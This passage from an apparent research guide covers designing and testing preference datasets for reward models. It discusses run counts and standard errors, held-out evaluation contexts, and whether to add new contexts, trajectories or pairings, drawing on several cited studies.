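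Each dataset needs several training runs, preferably with a new sample of pairs each time. If returns vary as much as in the QPA tests on the four-legged robot, where the standard deviation was about 300, five runs per dataset would give a standard error of about 190 on the difference between two averages. For a difference of 100 points to equal two standard errors, each dataset would need about 72 runs. A team that can't do that many runs should use a task with less variable results.

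The final test should use contexts that neither dataset contains. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a video-game character to reach one of three jump pads. Their reward model ranked over 90% of held-out comparisons correctly after training on about 100 comparisons, which can be drawn from just 15 trajectories. However, the held-out trajectories started from the same four locations as the training trajectories. That test was sufficient for their task, but a similar one wouldn't show whether a humanoid can run from an unfamiliar pose.

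*ResponseRank* (2025) gives another reason for a separate test. Its method trains reward models using information about how strong each preference is. Even when that information was random, the method beat the main baseline on held-out pairs from the same dataset, but not on RewardBench 2.

If the balanced dataset gives a better policy in new contexts, variety is probably responsible. If the two datasets give equally good policies, the team should look for another bottleneck. If random selection does as well as the balanced dataset, careful selection isn't worth the effort.

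### Choosing a remedy

The remedy depends on whether the candidate pool contains the missing contrast, so the team should inspect the spectrum for all possible pairs as well as the chosen ones.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| There are few contexts, or the improvement disappears in new ones | New contexts |
| No possible pair in the pool contains the contrast | New trajectories |
| The pool contains the contrast, but the chosen pairs rarely do | New pairings |

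A dataset also needs new contexts when a preference makes sense only for the prompts it already contains. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Adding more responses to the same prompts would reinforce the pattern, so the dataset needs prompts for which sustainability matters.

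PRISM needed new trajectories. All four training methods that Zhang and colleagues tried performed poorly with its original responses, and when very different methods fail in the same way, the data are a likely cause. In the Humanoid project, the pool already contained better pairs, so the researchers only needed to select them.

If a chatbot team must choose between collecting more prompts and more responses per prompt, *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) favours more responses. The extra responses in the sonnet experiment barely differed from the existing ones, which could explain why its result seems to contradict this. More responses are useful only if they add new contrasts, so the team should check a small batch before generating the rest. Pairing the existing trajectories differently is the easiest remedy to try first, since it requires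 no new ones.
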